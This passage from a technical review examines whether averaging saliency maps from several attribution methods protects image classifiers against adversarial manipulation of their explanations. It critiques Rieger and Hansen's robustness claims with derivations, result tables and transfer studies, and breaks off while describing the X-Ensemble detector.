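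The averages combined five methods: plain gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The edge detector is a baseline that marks outlines in the image without using the network.

| Network | Edge detector | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 71.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 74.5 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
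| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 79.6 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 68.3 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Rieger and Hansen write that both averages beat every single method on every network, but on ResNet50 AGG-Mean only ties with guided backpropagation. On the other networks, it beats the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points. This gain is useful, given that an edge detector scores within about eight points of the average. Averaging also means the user doesn't need to know which method suits which network, since the best one varies.

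The advantage was smaller in the other tests. On two collections of small, simple images, the averages performed about as well as the best single methods. On 90 photographs in which people had marked the important regions, AGG-Mean did about as well as SmoothGrad, and an average of just SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did better than both.

The inequality concerns squared error, so it doesn't explain these scores, which measure the area above a curve. The scores also don't apply to the attack experiments, where the average consisted of plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP.

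### Accuracy is not resistance

The inequality assumes that a true map exists, and one may not. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, so asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. On this view, methods can disagree because they measure different things, and the mean of their maps need not estimate anything.

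The more serious gap for a defender is that the inequality only describes several maps of one fixed image, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker changes the image. It also holds for any reference map. If the attacker's target replaces the true map, the same algebra proves that the average map is at least as close to the target as the individual maps are on average. The inequality is therefore no more evidence that averaging resists attack than that it helps the attacker.

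*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines a method's sensitivity as the average distance its map moves when the input changes to a nearby one with the same output. By the triangle inequality, a weighted mean of two methods is no more sensitive than the weighted average of their sensitivities. The same argument applies to the largest possible movement, which is what matters against an attacker. Even an attacker who knows all the methods cannot use such an input to move the averaged map further than the weighted average of the largest distances the individual maps can move. But if the attacker can move every individual map a long way, this bound allows the averaged map to move a long way too.

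Bhatt and colleagues make the stronger claim that the combination is at most as sensitive as any of its members alone. This fails when one member is a map that gives every pixel the same score. That map never changes, but its average with a gradient map does, so the average is more sensitive than the constant map.

Later work repeats the stronger reading. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness metric built on a weighted mean of explanations, cites Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that aggregation can reduce vulnerability to attack. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) credits earlier work with proving that an average of several methods is more robust to attack than a single explanation. Neither the error inequality nor the sensitivity bound proves that in general.

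### How far an attack moves the average

A better argument starts from the changes in the maps. Suppose an altered image shifts the map of method $j$ by a vector $s_j$, with one entry per pixel. The averaged map then shifts by the mean of these vectors. For simplicity, assume that every shift has the same length $d$, and let $c$ be the mean cosine between pairs of shifts. A cosine of 1 means that two maps change identically, and a cosine of 0 means that their changes are orthogonal.

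The squared length of the sum $s_1 + \dots + s_J$ contains $J$ products of a shift with itself, each equal to $d^2$. It also contains $J(J-1)$ products of two different shifts, which average $c\,d^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the squared shift of the averaged map:

$$\lVert \bar{s} \rVert^2 = d^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{J}\Big)c\right)$$

The table shows how far the average moves, as a multiple of $d$.

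| Number of methods | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 |

Averaging helps only to the extent that the shifts differ. With three methods and unrelated shifts, the averaged map moves a little more than half as far as each individual map. If the shifts are identical, it moves just as far as the individual maps. Adding more methods helps a lot when $c$ is zero but very little when $c$ is high, because the average shift never falls below $d\sqrt{c}$.

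*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) contains the same algebra for an average of decision trees. One part of the variance of the forest's prediction shrinks as the number of trees grows, while the part due to correlation between trees does not. A random forest draws its trees at random, without trying to make their errors correlate, but an attacker who knows the explanation methods can search for an altered image that shifts their maps in the same direction. A low $c$ under one attack therefore doesn't guarantee a low $c$ under another.

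An attacker who alters an image to manipulate only one explanation method may leave the other methods' maps unchanged. If the attacked map shifts by $d$, the average of three maps then shifts by $d/3$. How often this happens depends on how well attacks transfer between methods, which researchers have to measure.

A smaller shift can also be misleading, because averaging flattens maps. For example, averaging a gradient map with the map that has the same score at every pixel halves every shift that an attacker can cause, and therefore the distance between the maps before and after the attack. But the ranking of the pixels is as easy to manipulate as before, and the correlation between the two maps doesn't improve.

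The same effect occurs with real methods whose maps differ. Let $q$ be the mean correlation between the original maps, and suppose they all have equally strong contrast. The contrast of the average then shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{1/J + (1-1/J)q}$, for the same reason that the shift shrinks by a factor containing $c$. If $q$ and $c$ are equal, averaging leaves the shift just as large relative to the map. For three methods with $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, the relative shift falls to 71% of its original size. With $q = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, it grows by 41%. So averaging protects the pattern of a map when the changes an attack makes to the methods' maps are less similar to each other than the original maps are.

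### Four methods on one small function

The function $\max(a, b)$ from the previous section shows how similar the weaknesses of different methods can be. When the attacker moves the input from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$, the output stays at 1.00 and the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. For methods that need a baseline, we use $(0, 0)$.

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with zero. At the original input, removing $a$ lowers the output from 1.00 to 0.99, and removing $b$ changes nothing. The raw scores are $(0.01, 0)$, which become $(1, 0)$ after rescaling. At the altered input, the rescaled scores are $(0, 1)$.

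Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to the input. On the way to $(1.00, 0.99)$, $a$ is always the larger feature, so it receives all the credit and the map is again $(1, 0)$. On the way to $(0.99, 1.00)$, all the credit goes to $b$. The map flips just as it does with the plain gradient, even though the method collects gradients along a whole path, because each path stays on one side of the line $a = b$.

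The Shapley values here are computed by setting absent features to their baseline values, a version that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls baseline Shapley. At the original input, if $a$ comes first, it adds 1.00 and $b$ adds nothing. If $b$ comes first, it adds 0.99 and $a$ adds 0.01. The averages over the two orders are $(0.505, 0.495)$ at the original input and $(0.495, 0.505)$ at the altered one.

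An average of gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients therefore moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, exactly as far as each member. These methods work differently and need different access to the model, but here $c = 1$ and combining them gains nothing. An average of gradients and Shapley values moves from about $(0.75, 0.25)$ to $(0.25, 0.75)$, roughly half as far as the gradient alone. The gain comes entirely from the Shapley values, which would have been far steadier on their own. An average of all four methods moves from about $(0.88, 0.12)$ to $(0.12, 0.88)$, because the three fragile methods outweigh the steady one.

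In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) study the same function, $\max(a, b)$, because it arises naturally in ReLU networks. They show that the two methods can assign quite different scores on it. Their simulations with fitted networks found smaller differences overall, so the methods may disagree less on real models than on $\max(a, b)$.

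It also gives a concrete reason to doubt that a true map exists. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the closely related function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients. Integrated gradients assigns everything to $x_1$, the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values give each feature one half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The mean of the two is $(0.75, 0.25)$, which is correct under neither definition.

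### Do different methods smooth one another?

Rieger and Hansen explain the average's resistance differently. Dombrowski and colleagues had attributed the maps' vulnerability to sharp bends in the network's function, and had found that SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs made maps harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging a few diverse methods creates similar smoothness with much less computation than SmoothGrad, which typically needs 10 to 50 gradient computations per image. They did not measure smoothness, however, and the small example suggests that the two kinds of averaging do different things.

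*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad's map equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model. SmoothGrad therefore explains the blurred model instead of the original. Blurring rounds off the corner of $\max(a, b)$, so the gradient changes gradually as the input crosses the line $a = b$.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derive a limit on how quickly the expected map can change under this kind of averaging. The limit is a constant times the model's largest gradient, divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise. They give the constant as 1/2, which is slightly too small because $\max(a, b)$ requires at least 0.56, but a limit of this form does hold.

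A combination of methods has no comparable limit unless its members have one. The table shows this for pairs of inputs $(1, 1-t)$ and $(1-t, 1)$, which get closer together as $t$ falls. Each entry is the distance between the maps for the two inputs, and SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Explanation | t = 0.1 | t = 0.01 | t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
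| Average of gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average of gradient and Shapley values | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shapley values | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.74 | 0.080 | 0.0080 |

SmoothGrad and Shapley value maps change continuously with the input, but gradient maps can jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. Averaging the gradient with Shapley values halves the jump but doesn't remove it. An average of several methods can remove a jump only if their individual jumps cancel exactly.

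In a deep network, the maps from different methods might jump at different inputs or in different directions, which would make each jump in the average smaller. This would be a kind of smoothing, the most favourable reading of the conjecture. But the methods that Rieger and Hansen combined have much in common. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass backward only through ReLUs that are switched on, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, so the same ReLU switching on or off can make both maps jump. Whether those jumps point in different directions is again a question about $c$. The shift formula therefore explains as much of the average's resistance as the conjecture does, and it doesn't require the combined map to be smooth.

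### One combined map or several separate ones

A defender who has computed three maps can check each one instead of averaging them. This gives the attacker a harder task, because an attack on the average has to match only one map.

Suppose the attacker wants the averaged map of a three-pixel image to be $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. Two methods could produce this average with the maps $(0.4, 0, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.4, 0.6)$, neither of which matches the target. The attack succeeds completely if the defender looks only at the average, but a defender who looks at both maps can see that the methods disagree about which of the first two pixels matters.

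The identity behind the error inequality shows the difference in general. With the target $h^t$ as the reference map, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - h^t \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E} - h^t \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar{E} \rVert^2$$

An attacker who targets the average only needs to make the first term on the right small. If the defender checks every map against the same standard, the attacker must make the whole left side small, and so must also remove the disagreement. AGG-Var falls between the two because it lowers the scores of pixels on which the methods disagree, though only slightly with Rieger and Hansen's constant.

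A rough count suggests that manipulating several maps at once is much harder than manipulating one. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the attacker can adjust, and a map with one score per pixel has 50,176. Matching one map exactly therefore imposes about a third as many constraints as there are values to adjust, while matching three imposes about as many constraints as values, even before the attacker holds any of the network's 1,000 outputs fixed. This count doesn't prove that the attack is harder, because the network is non-linear and the attacker needs only an approximate match. The maps may also depend on one another, in which case an attack that fools one would largely fool the rest.

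Checking the methods' maps for disagreement gives the user an alarm at best, whereas averaging gives them a single map to read. To decide when to raise the alarm, the defender would need to know how much disagreement is normal for the model and methods used, since attribution methods often disagree about untouched images. Rieger and Hansen tested only the averaged map, so their experiments can't show whether checking would work better.

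Comparing the methods' maps would not help a defender detect the attack on $\max(a, b)$. Gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients agree perfectly both before and after the attack. Shapley values disagree with them, but the distance between the Shapley map and the other three is 0.70 at both the original and altered inputs, so a defender who sees only the altered input can't tell from the disagreement that it was altered.

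## The attack on the averaged map, its results and its limits

Rieger and Hansen tested the averaged map against an attacker who knew the network's weights, the three methods in the average and their equal shares, and who could change any pixel. The attack moved the averaged map a long way towards the target, but not as far as it moved the maps of single methods.

### The set-up and the score

Rieger and Hansen attacked a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, using an average of maps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. Their attack had the same aim as that of Dombrowski and colleagues and, unless they note otherwise, the same settings. Each run altered one photograph to make its map resemble that of another photograph.

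The researchers ran the attack on a hundred images and made a separate set of altered images for each single method and for the average, so each was tested on images made specifically to manipulate its map. They also attacked integrated gradients for comparison, but left it out of the average because it needs about thirty times as much computation as the other methods.

Two unrelated photographs can have similar maps before anyone attacks them, and how similar they are depends on the method. Rieger and Hansen therefore subtract the starting similarity:

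$$\text{score} = m(E_{target}, E_{attacked}) - m(E_{target}, E_{original})$$

Here $m$ compares two maps, for example by their correlation. If the original map has a correlation of 0.15 with the target and the attacked map has a correlation of 0.90, the score is 0.75. A score of zero means the attack brought the map no closer to the target. When $m$ is mean squared error, a successful attack gives a negative score because it reduces the error.

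### How far the attack moved each map

The table shows the average scores. Its last column gives the mean squared difference between the altered images and the originals.

| Explanation attacked | Correlation with target | Top-10% overlap with target | Squared error (× 10⁻⁹) | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | +0.74 | +0.40 | −0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | +0.77 | +0.42 | −3.25 | 0.0110 |
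| LRP | +0.81 | +0.49 | −1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.82 | +0.47 | −1.76 | 0.0102 |
| Averaged map | +0.54 | +0.24 | −0.89 | 0.0013 |

The attack on the averaged map achieved about 70% of what it achieved on the three members separately when measured by correlation, and about 55% when measured by top-10% overlap. These gaps are far larger than the standard errors (at most 0.02), so random variation in the choice of images is unlikely to explain them.

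The average barely beat plain gradients on squared error. Rieger and Hansen remark that this measure corresponds poorly to the changes people see, probably because a few extreme pixels can dominate it. Squared error also depends on contrast. Two maps with the same mean, the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $r$ have a mean squared error of $2v(1-r)$, so a given rise in correlation reduces the error more when the maps have strong contrast.

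This explains why guided backpropagation has by far the largest fall in squared error, even though its correlation rose about as much as plain gradients' did. Dividing each fall in error by twice the rise in correlation gives a rough estimate of $v$. In units of 10⁻⁹, it is 0.6 for plain gradients, 2.1 for guided backpropagation, 0.9 for LRP and 0.8 for the average. The averaged map was therefore probably sharper than the plain gradient map, because guided backpropagation added contrast. With the contrast of a gradient map, the averaged map's error would have fallen by only about 0.67, so the near-tie understates the average's advantage. Correlation and overlap are better measures than squared error for this comparison.

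None of these scores measures how much of the original map survived, but they do limit it, because correlations behave like the cosines of angles. If an averaged map's correlation with the target rose from 0.20 to 0.74, its correlation with its own original could be at most about 0.81, and it could be far lower. For a plain gradient map whose correlation with the target rose from 0.20 to 0.94, the limit is about 0.52. Rieger and Hansen show examples in which the averaged map largely keeps its original appearance while the single maps do not. These examples fit the limits, but Rieger and Hansen do not measure how much of the original maps survived across the hundred images.

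### Emptying the centre of the map

In a second test, the attacker tried to make a square in the middle of the image look irrelevant. Moving relevance out of a chosen area was one of the goals that Ghorbani and colleagues had proposed. Rieger and Hansen describe the square as a quarter of the image in size, and chose the centre because it usually contains the object that determines the label.

| Explanation attacked | Share of relevance in the square before | Share after | Proportion kept |
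|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.34 | 0.021 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.008 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.015 | 4% |
| LRP | 0.37 | 0.004 | 1% |
| Averaged map | 0.37 | 0.051 | 14% |

The averaged map kept more than twice as much relevance in the central square as the best single method, but it still lost 86% of the relevance there. After the attack, the square held about 5% of the map's total relevance. If the square covers a quarter of the image, it would hold 25% in a uniform map. Someone looking at the attacked average would probably conclude that the network had largely ignored the centre of the image.

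The result shows that attacking three methods together was harder than attacking them one at a time. If a single image could have emptied all three methods' maps as thoroughly as three separate images did, the average would have kept about 1% of the total relevance in the square. It kept about five times as much. However, Rieger and Hansen do not report how much the images changed in this test, so the attack on the average may have altered the pixels less.

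### The word "robust"

In the abstract, Rieger and Hansen write that averaging makes the network "robust against manipulation", even when the attacker knows the weights and the explanation methods. Their figures support the weaker claim that the attack they used worked less well on the average than on single methods. Raising the correlation by 0.54 is a partial success for the attacker, and removing 86% of the central relevance is close to a complete one.

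In the paper's conclusion, they make the weaker claim that averages are more robust than individual methods, and in the appendix they concede that an average is "not completely robust" to the blank-square attack. A reader who sees only the abstract would miss this. Noppel and Wressnegger found a similar problem across the field, where different authors use the same phrase for different kinds of robustness.

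The abstract also presents the defence as an answer to fairwashing, for example by a company that wants to hide discrimination in its hiring. Such a company could normally change its own model, whereas the attacker in these experiments could change only the input. Rieger and Hansen acknowledge this difference and note that attacks on a model's weights had already worked against every explanation method considered in earlier work.

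### Less change to the image

The images altered to attack the averaged map differed least from the originals. Rieger and Hansen take this as support for their view that averaging removes weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It could also mean that the attack on the average was not pushed as hard.

The loss function that Dombrowski and colleagues give penalises distance from the target map and changes in the network's output, but not changes to the pixels, so the attacker was not trying to minimise the change to the image. Each search ran for a fixed number of steps, and the final image was whatever those steps produced. If the altered image still looked normal, the attacker could have run more steps.

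The next table gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter by dividing each gain in correlation by the typical change per pixel. That change is the square root of the mean squared difference, scaled to equal 1 for the average.

| Explanation attacked | Typical pixel change, relative to the average | Gain in correlation | Gain per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged map | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
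| Plain gradients | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| LRP | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

By this calculation, the averaged map was the easiest to move. The calculation is unfair to the averaged map, though, because the first small changes to an image probably move a map more than later ones do. Once a map's correlation with the target reaches 0.9, further changes to the image can raise it only slightly.

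The means for guided backpropagation and integrated gradients are also poor guides to the typical image. Their standard errors imply that the change had a standard deviation more than twice its mean, so a few heavily altered images must have raised the figures. The comparison with plain gradients is clearer. The attacker changed the pixels about 1.4 times as much against plain gradients as against the average, and gained about 1.4 times as much correlation. On these numbers alone, the smaller change to the image could explain the average's whole advantage over plain gradients.

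An experimenter could settle the matter by comparing all the explanations at the same amount of image change. Rieger and Hansen report no such comparison. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a fixed limit on the change as the usual way to keep such attacks imperceptible, and Ghorbani and colleagues used one.

### Settings borrowed from another attack

The attacker's success also depends on the size of each step and the number of steps. Dombrowski and colleagues chose these settings separately for each method:

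| Explanation attacked | Step size | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.001 | 1,500 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.001 | 1,500 |
| LRP | 0.0002 | 1,500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.005 | 500 |

They also changed the settings between networks, using 4,000 steps for AlexNet, for instance. Rieger and Hansen attacked the average with the settings for plain gradients, a step size of 0.001 and 1,500 steps, and do not report trying others. That step size is five times the one used for LRP, which makes up a third of the average, and nothing indicates that it suited the combination.

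The three methods may also require opposite changes to the same pixel. Brightening it might bring the gradient map closer to the target while moving the LRP map further away. The two effects then partly cancel, and in plain gradient descent the pixel's value changes less at each step. This conflict would be a real obstacle for the attacker, but a larger step or a longer search might overcome much of it. Small image changes would be expected in either case, so they can't show how much resistance would remain against a more persistent attacker.

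Dombrowski and colleagues adapted their attack to SmoothGrad by tripling the step size for gradient maps and raising it by half for LRP. The altered images then differed from the originals at least as much as in the attacks on unsmoothed maps, but the smoothed maps ended up further from their targets than the unsmoothed ones did. This is stronger evidence that SmoothGrad resists manipulation than it would be if the images had changed less.

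SmoothGrad would also have been a natural comparison, since Rieger and Hansen conjecture that their average achieves similar smoothness with less computation. Their appendix mentions it as a comparison, but their tables of attack results omit it.

Another possible cause of failure is that the attacker searches for an image on a softplus copy of the network but tests it on the original. An attack on the average could succeed on the copy and work less well on the original. Measuring the averaged map's distance from the target on both networks would show whether this happened. If it did, searching on a closer approximation of the original might work better.

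### How much room the correlation had to rise

Subtracting the starting similarity also makes scores hard to compare between maps. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a map that already resembles the target can gain less. A gain of 0.54 could raise one map's correlation with the target from 0.10 to 0.64 and another's from 0.40 to 0.94. Both attacks would get the same score, although only the second nearly reproduces the target.

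Rieger and Hansen do not tabulate the starting correlations, but their results give upper bounds. Plain gradients gained 0.74 on average, and a correlation cannot exceed 1, so their mean starting correlation was at most 0.26. For LRP, it was at most 0.19. Averaging the maps raises the starting correlation somewhat because it removes some of what is specific to each method and keeps what they share.

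How much it rises depends on how similar the members' maps are. The contrast estimates above suggest a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the maps of the three methods for the same image. Suppose the members have equal contrast, and that maps of two different photographs have a correlation of 0.20, whichever methods produced them. The correlation between the two averaged maps is then

$$\frac{0.20}{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

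Even with 0.26 in place of 0.20, the averaged maps would start at only about 0.35. The attack achieved a gain of 0.54 out of a possible 0.65. A higher starting point may therefore explain some of the average's apparent advantage over single methods, but probably not most of it. The average also did best in the blank-square test, which avoids this problem because all the maps began with similar shares of relevance in the square.

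### Three related methods on one network

Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP under its usual rules, the three methods in the average, pass nothing back through a ReLU that is switched off. LRP behaves this way because it distributes relevance in proportion to each neuron's activation. An attacker who switches a ReLU on or off can therefore affect all three maps at once.

A more varied set of methods might resist manipulation better. Grad-CAM was an obvious candidate because its coarse maps come from the last convolutional layer. Rieger and Hansen left it out of the attack tests, both as a member of the average and as a comparison, because they wanted methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek lists an attack on Grad-CAM through altered images, by Subramanya and colleagues, so including it would not have guaranteed a member that resists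 manipulation.

The five-method average that scored well for accuracy on ImageNet did include Grad-CAM. Rieger and Hansen therefore did not show both high accuracy on that test and resistance to attack for any single combination.

All the attacks used VGG-16, an architecture from 2014. A method's resistance can vary a great deal between networks, as Vitrack Tamam and colleagues found for guided backpropagation, so the resistance of an average that includes guided backpropagation could vary too. The experiments also did not cover vision transformers, for which some of the best attribution methods are newer than the three tested here.

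### How later authors describe the result

Later descriptions tend to repeat the conclusion without the numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI*, a KDnuggets article for a general technical audience, says that combining explanations "produces robust results". *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) calls the average "an effective defense", but adds that it may let in explanations specific to one method. That paper deals with backdoored models, whose weights the attacker has changed, and Rieger and Hansen did not test the average against such an attacker.

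Baniecki and Biecek misdescribe part of the experiment. They write that the combined explanation stays close to the original because the attack targets only one method. In the main test, the attacker targeted the average itself, which included guided backpropagation, the method they show under attack. Their account understates the attacker's capability. It also makes the result sound better than it was, since the attacked average had moved substantially towards the target.

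The same survey calls attacks designed to get around a defence "currently unexplored" in this field. Such work was scarce, but the survey overlooks two early attempts: the attack on the averaged map and the attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues on smoothed maps. Nobody seems to have followed up the attack on the averaged map with a more thorough one.

In a dissertation examined in April 2026, Noppel still writes that imperceptible changes to the input can manipulate saliency maps arbitrarily, and proposes a defence based on training the model. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Rieger and Hansen's experiment or a stronger attack on their averaged map.

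## Whether an attack on one method misleads another

Rieger and Hansen expected averaging to work because earlier research had found that attacks transfer poorly from one attribution method to another. That finding comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which studied a different kind of attack. In this explanation-preserving attack, the attacker changes the label and tries to keep the saliency map looking normal.

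### Changing the label behind an unchanged map

An ordinary attack on the label usually changes the map as well, so an analyst who checks the map may notice that something is wrong. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues search for an altered image that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_t(x_{adv}) + \lambda\, \lVert h(x_{adv}) - h(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $f_t(x_{adv})$ is the probability the network gives to a false class the attacker chose, $h(x)$ is the map of the original image, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the map gets. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, the attack produced the false label at least 96% of the time, and the maps looked much like the originals.

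When an attacker alters the saliency map but keeps the label, a second method helps if its map stays the same. If the attacker instead changes the label and hides the change, the second method's map needs to change visibly to be of help. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that making explanations more stable helps an attacker who is hiding a changed label.

The experiment still provides some evidence about the first attacker, because both attacks adjust pixels until one method's map takes a chosen form. For either attack, transfer means that another method's map takes that form too. Zhang and colleagues also used false targets, such as a patch at a random position or the map of an unrelated photograph, and the attack still worked on the method it was made for. But they measured transfer only for attacks that aimed at a normal map.

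### Transfer between four methods

The four chosen methods work in different ways. One is plain gradients. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, adds up the grids of the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by the network's final weight for the class. MASK searches each image for a small area that makes the class score collapse when noise replaces it. RTS trains a second network in advance to draw such an area in a single pass.

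For ResNet-50, the table gives the average difference per pixel between the attacked image's map and the original's. Lower numbers mean the map looks more normal. The last column is for PGD, a standard attack that targets only the label, not the explanation. Typical differences vary between methods, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Map computed with | Attack on plain gradients | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on no method (PGD) |
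|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Each attack worked far better on its own method than on any other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks seem to transfer little, with other methods' maps about as abnormal as under PGD. This fits the attacks on plain gradients and MASK fairly well, though in five of their six cross-method results, the other method's map was further from normal than under PGD.

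The attacks on CAM and RTS transferred better. Attacking CAM reduced the difference on MASK from 0.28 to 0.18, about half the reduction from attacking MASK directly. It also reduced the difference on RTS from 0.22 to 0.13, over 40% of the reduction from a direct attack. Attacking RTS also made the CAM and MASK maps more normal. CAM and RTS both depend on deep features of an image network, which may be why an attack on one helps mislead the other.

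If a defender averaged the CAM, MASK and RTS maps, an attack on CAM alone could move the average by at most 0.12 per pixel, the mean of the changes in the three maps (0.05, 0.18 and 0.13). The corresponding limit for PGD is 0.24. An attacker who didn't know about the other two methods could therefore keep the combined map fairly close to normal.

The table gives no measure of spread, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The 0.74 for attacks on MASK viewed through RTS is far out of line with the other results, and the researchers don't explain it. The four methods also belong to different families, so the results can't show how attacks transfer between closely related methods such as plain gradients and guided backpropagation.

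### One aspect of the model at a time

Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer poorly between methods because each method captures only one aspect of the model. Plain gradients measure local sensitivity, CAM uses deep features, and MASK measures only how the output responds to changes in the input. To fool one method, an attacker has to make the network's behaviour look normal only in the aspect that method captures.

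They therefore propose using several complementary methods together as a defence. They warn that different methods can give quite different maps, which makes it hard to combine them in a way that reveals an attack, and that the attacker can also optimise against all of them at once. They leave both problems for later work and do not test an ensemble.

The proof that integrated gradients ties the map to the prediction covers only models with a single output, so adding this method may not solve the problem for a classifier with many classes. The method's scores sum to the output's change from the baseline, so an attack that raises the probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 must change the "cat" map by raising its total score by 1. But a classifier with many classes usually shows the map for whichever class it predicts. It would show a "dog" map before the attack and a "cat" map afterwards. The scores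 in each could add up to nearly 1, and the proof doesn't rule out that the two maps are identical.

### Reading an attacked image with another method

Rieger and Hansen tested whether an attack on one explanation method also misleads another when the attacker changes the saliency map but not the predicted label. They altered a hundred images so that guided backpropagation would produce a target map, then computed LRP maps of the altered images. For most images, the LRP map moved less towards the target than the guided backpropagation map did, as measured by both correlation and top-10% overlap. They also plotted the other pairs of methods but gave no average transfer scores.

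The result shows that the attacker lost much of their control over the map, but the LRP map may still have been damaged, because the scores measure only movement towards the target. An attack that moved the map a long way in some other direction would still count as a failed transfer.

One of their conclusions suggests that such damage does occur. They were surprised to find that an average including the attacked method was more robust than switching to a different method. Suppose an attack on guided backpropagation moves its map by a distance $d$ and moves the other two maps by $l$ each, all in unrelated directions. The average of the three then moves by $\sqrt{d^2 + 2l^2}/3$. Switching methods would give a movement of $l$, so the average is more robust only if $d$ is less than about $2.6\,l$. If the other maps hardly moved, switching would be the better defence.

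In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger judged that an attack on one explanation method generally does not transfer to another, unless the methods are from the same family or the attack is designed to transfer. They cite earlier papers for this and add no measurements of their own.

More recent work adds few figures on transfer between explanation methods. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) found perturbations that each change the labels of many images while keeping their maps closer to normal, but they attacked each method separately. Babadi and Karimipour's (2026) transfer figures compare versions of CLIP, all explained in the same way, so they don't measure transfer between methods.

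### Keeping the method secret, or choosing it at random

If attacks transfer poorly between methods, a defender could use a single method without revealing which. Rieger and Hansen describe this as having an arsenal of methods, where the defender either keeps one secret or picks one at random.

If the system always uses the same secret explanation method, an attacker who knows the network's weights could probably identify it quickly. The attacker could submit an ordinary photograph, compute its map with every common method, and see which one matches the map that the system returns, so secrecy works only if the attacker never sees any of the system's maps.

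Choosing a method at random for each image is harder to defeat. With three methods, if an attack on one never misleads another, an attack prepared for one method would succeed a third of the time. The defender would have to use the same method every time the same image was submitted, because otherwise the attacker could resubmit it until the targeted method was chosen.

An attacker could respond by preparing one image for all three methods, minimising the average distance between their maps and the target. This is harder than attacking the averaged map, because each map has to resemble the target by itself, as it would if a defender checked them all. The drawback of this defence is that users would see different kinds of map from one image to the next and could not easily compare them.

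### Using the maps as an alarm

A defender can also use several maps to detect an attack, without combining them into one explanation. This works only if the attack leaves some trace in the maps, and the trace may not be obvious. *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (2024) compared maps with the correct regions of the images and found almost the same agreement whether or not the images had been attacked. Checking only whether a map covers the right object would therefore have given a defender little evidence of an attack.

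Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, trained networks to find subtler traces. Their system, X-Ensemble, works in four steps:

1. Compute maps of the predicted class with plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP.
2. Give each map to its own small network, the detector, which judges whether the image is clean or attacked. A fifth detector sees only the image.
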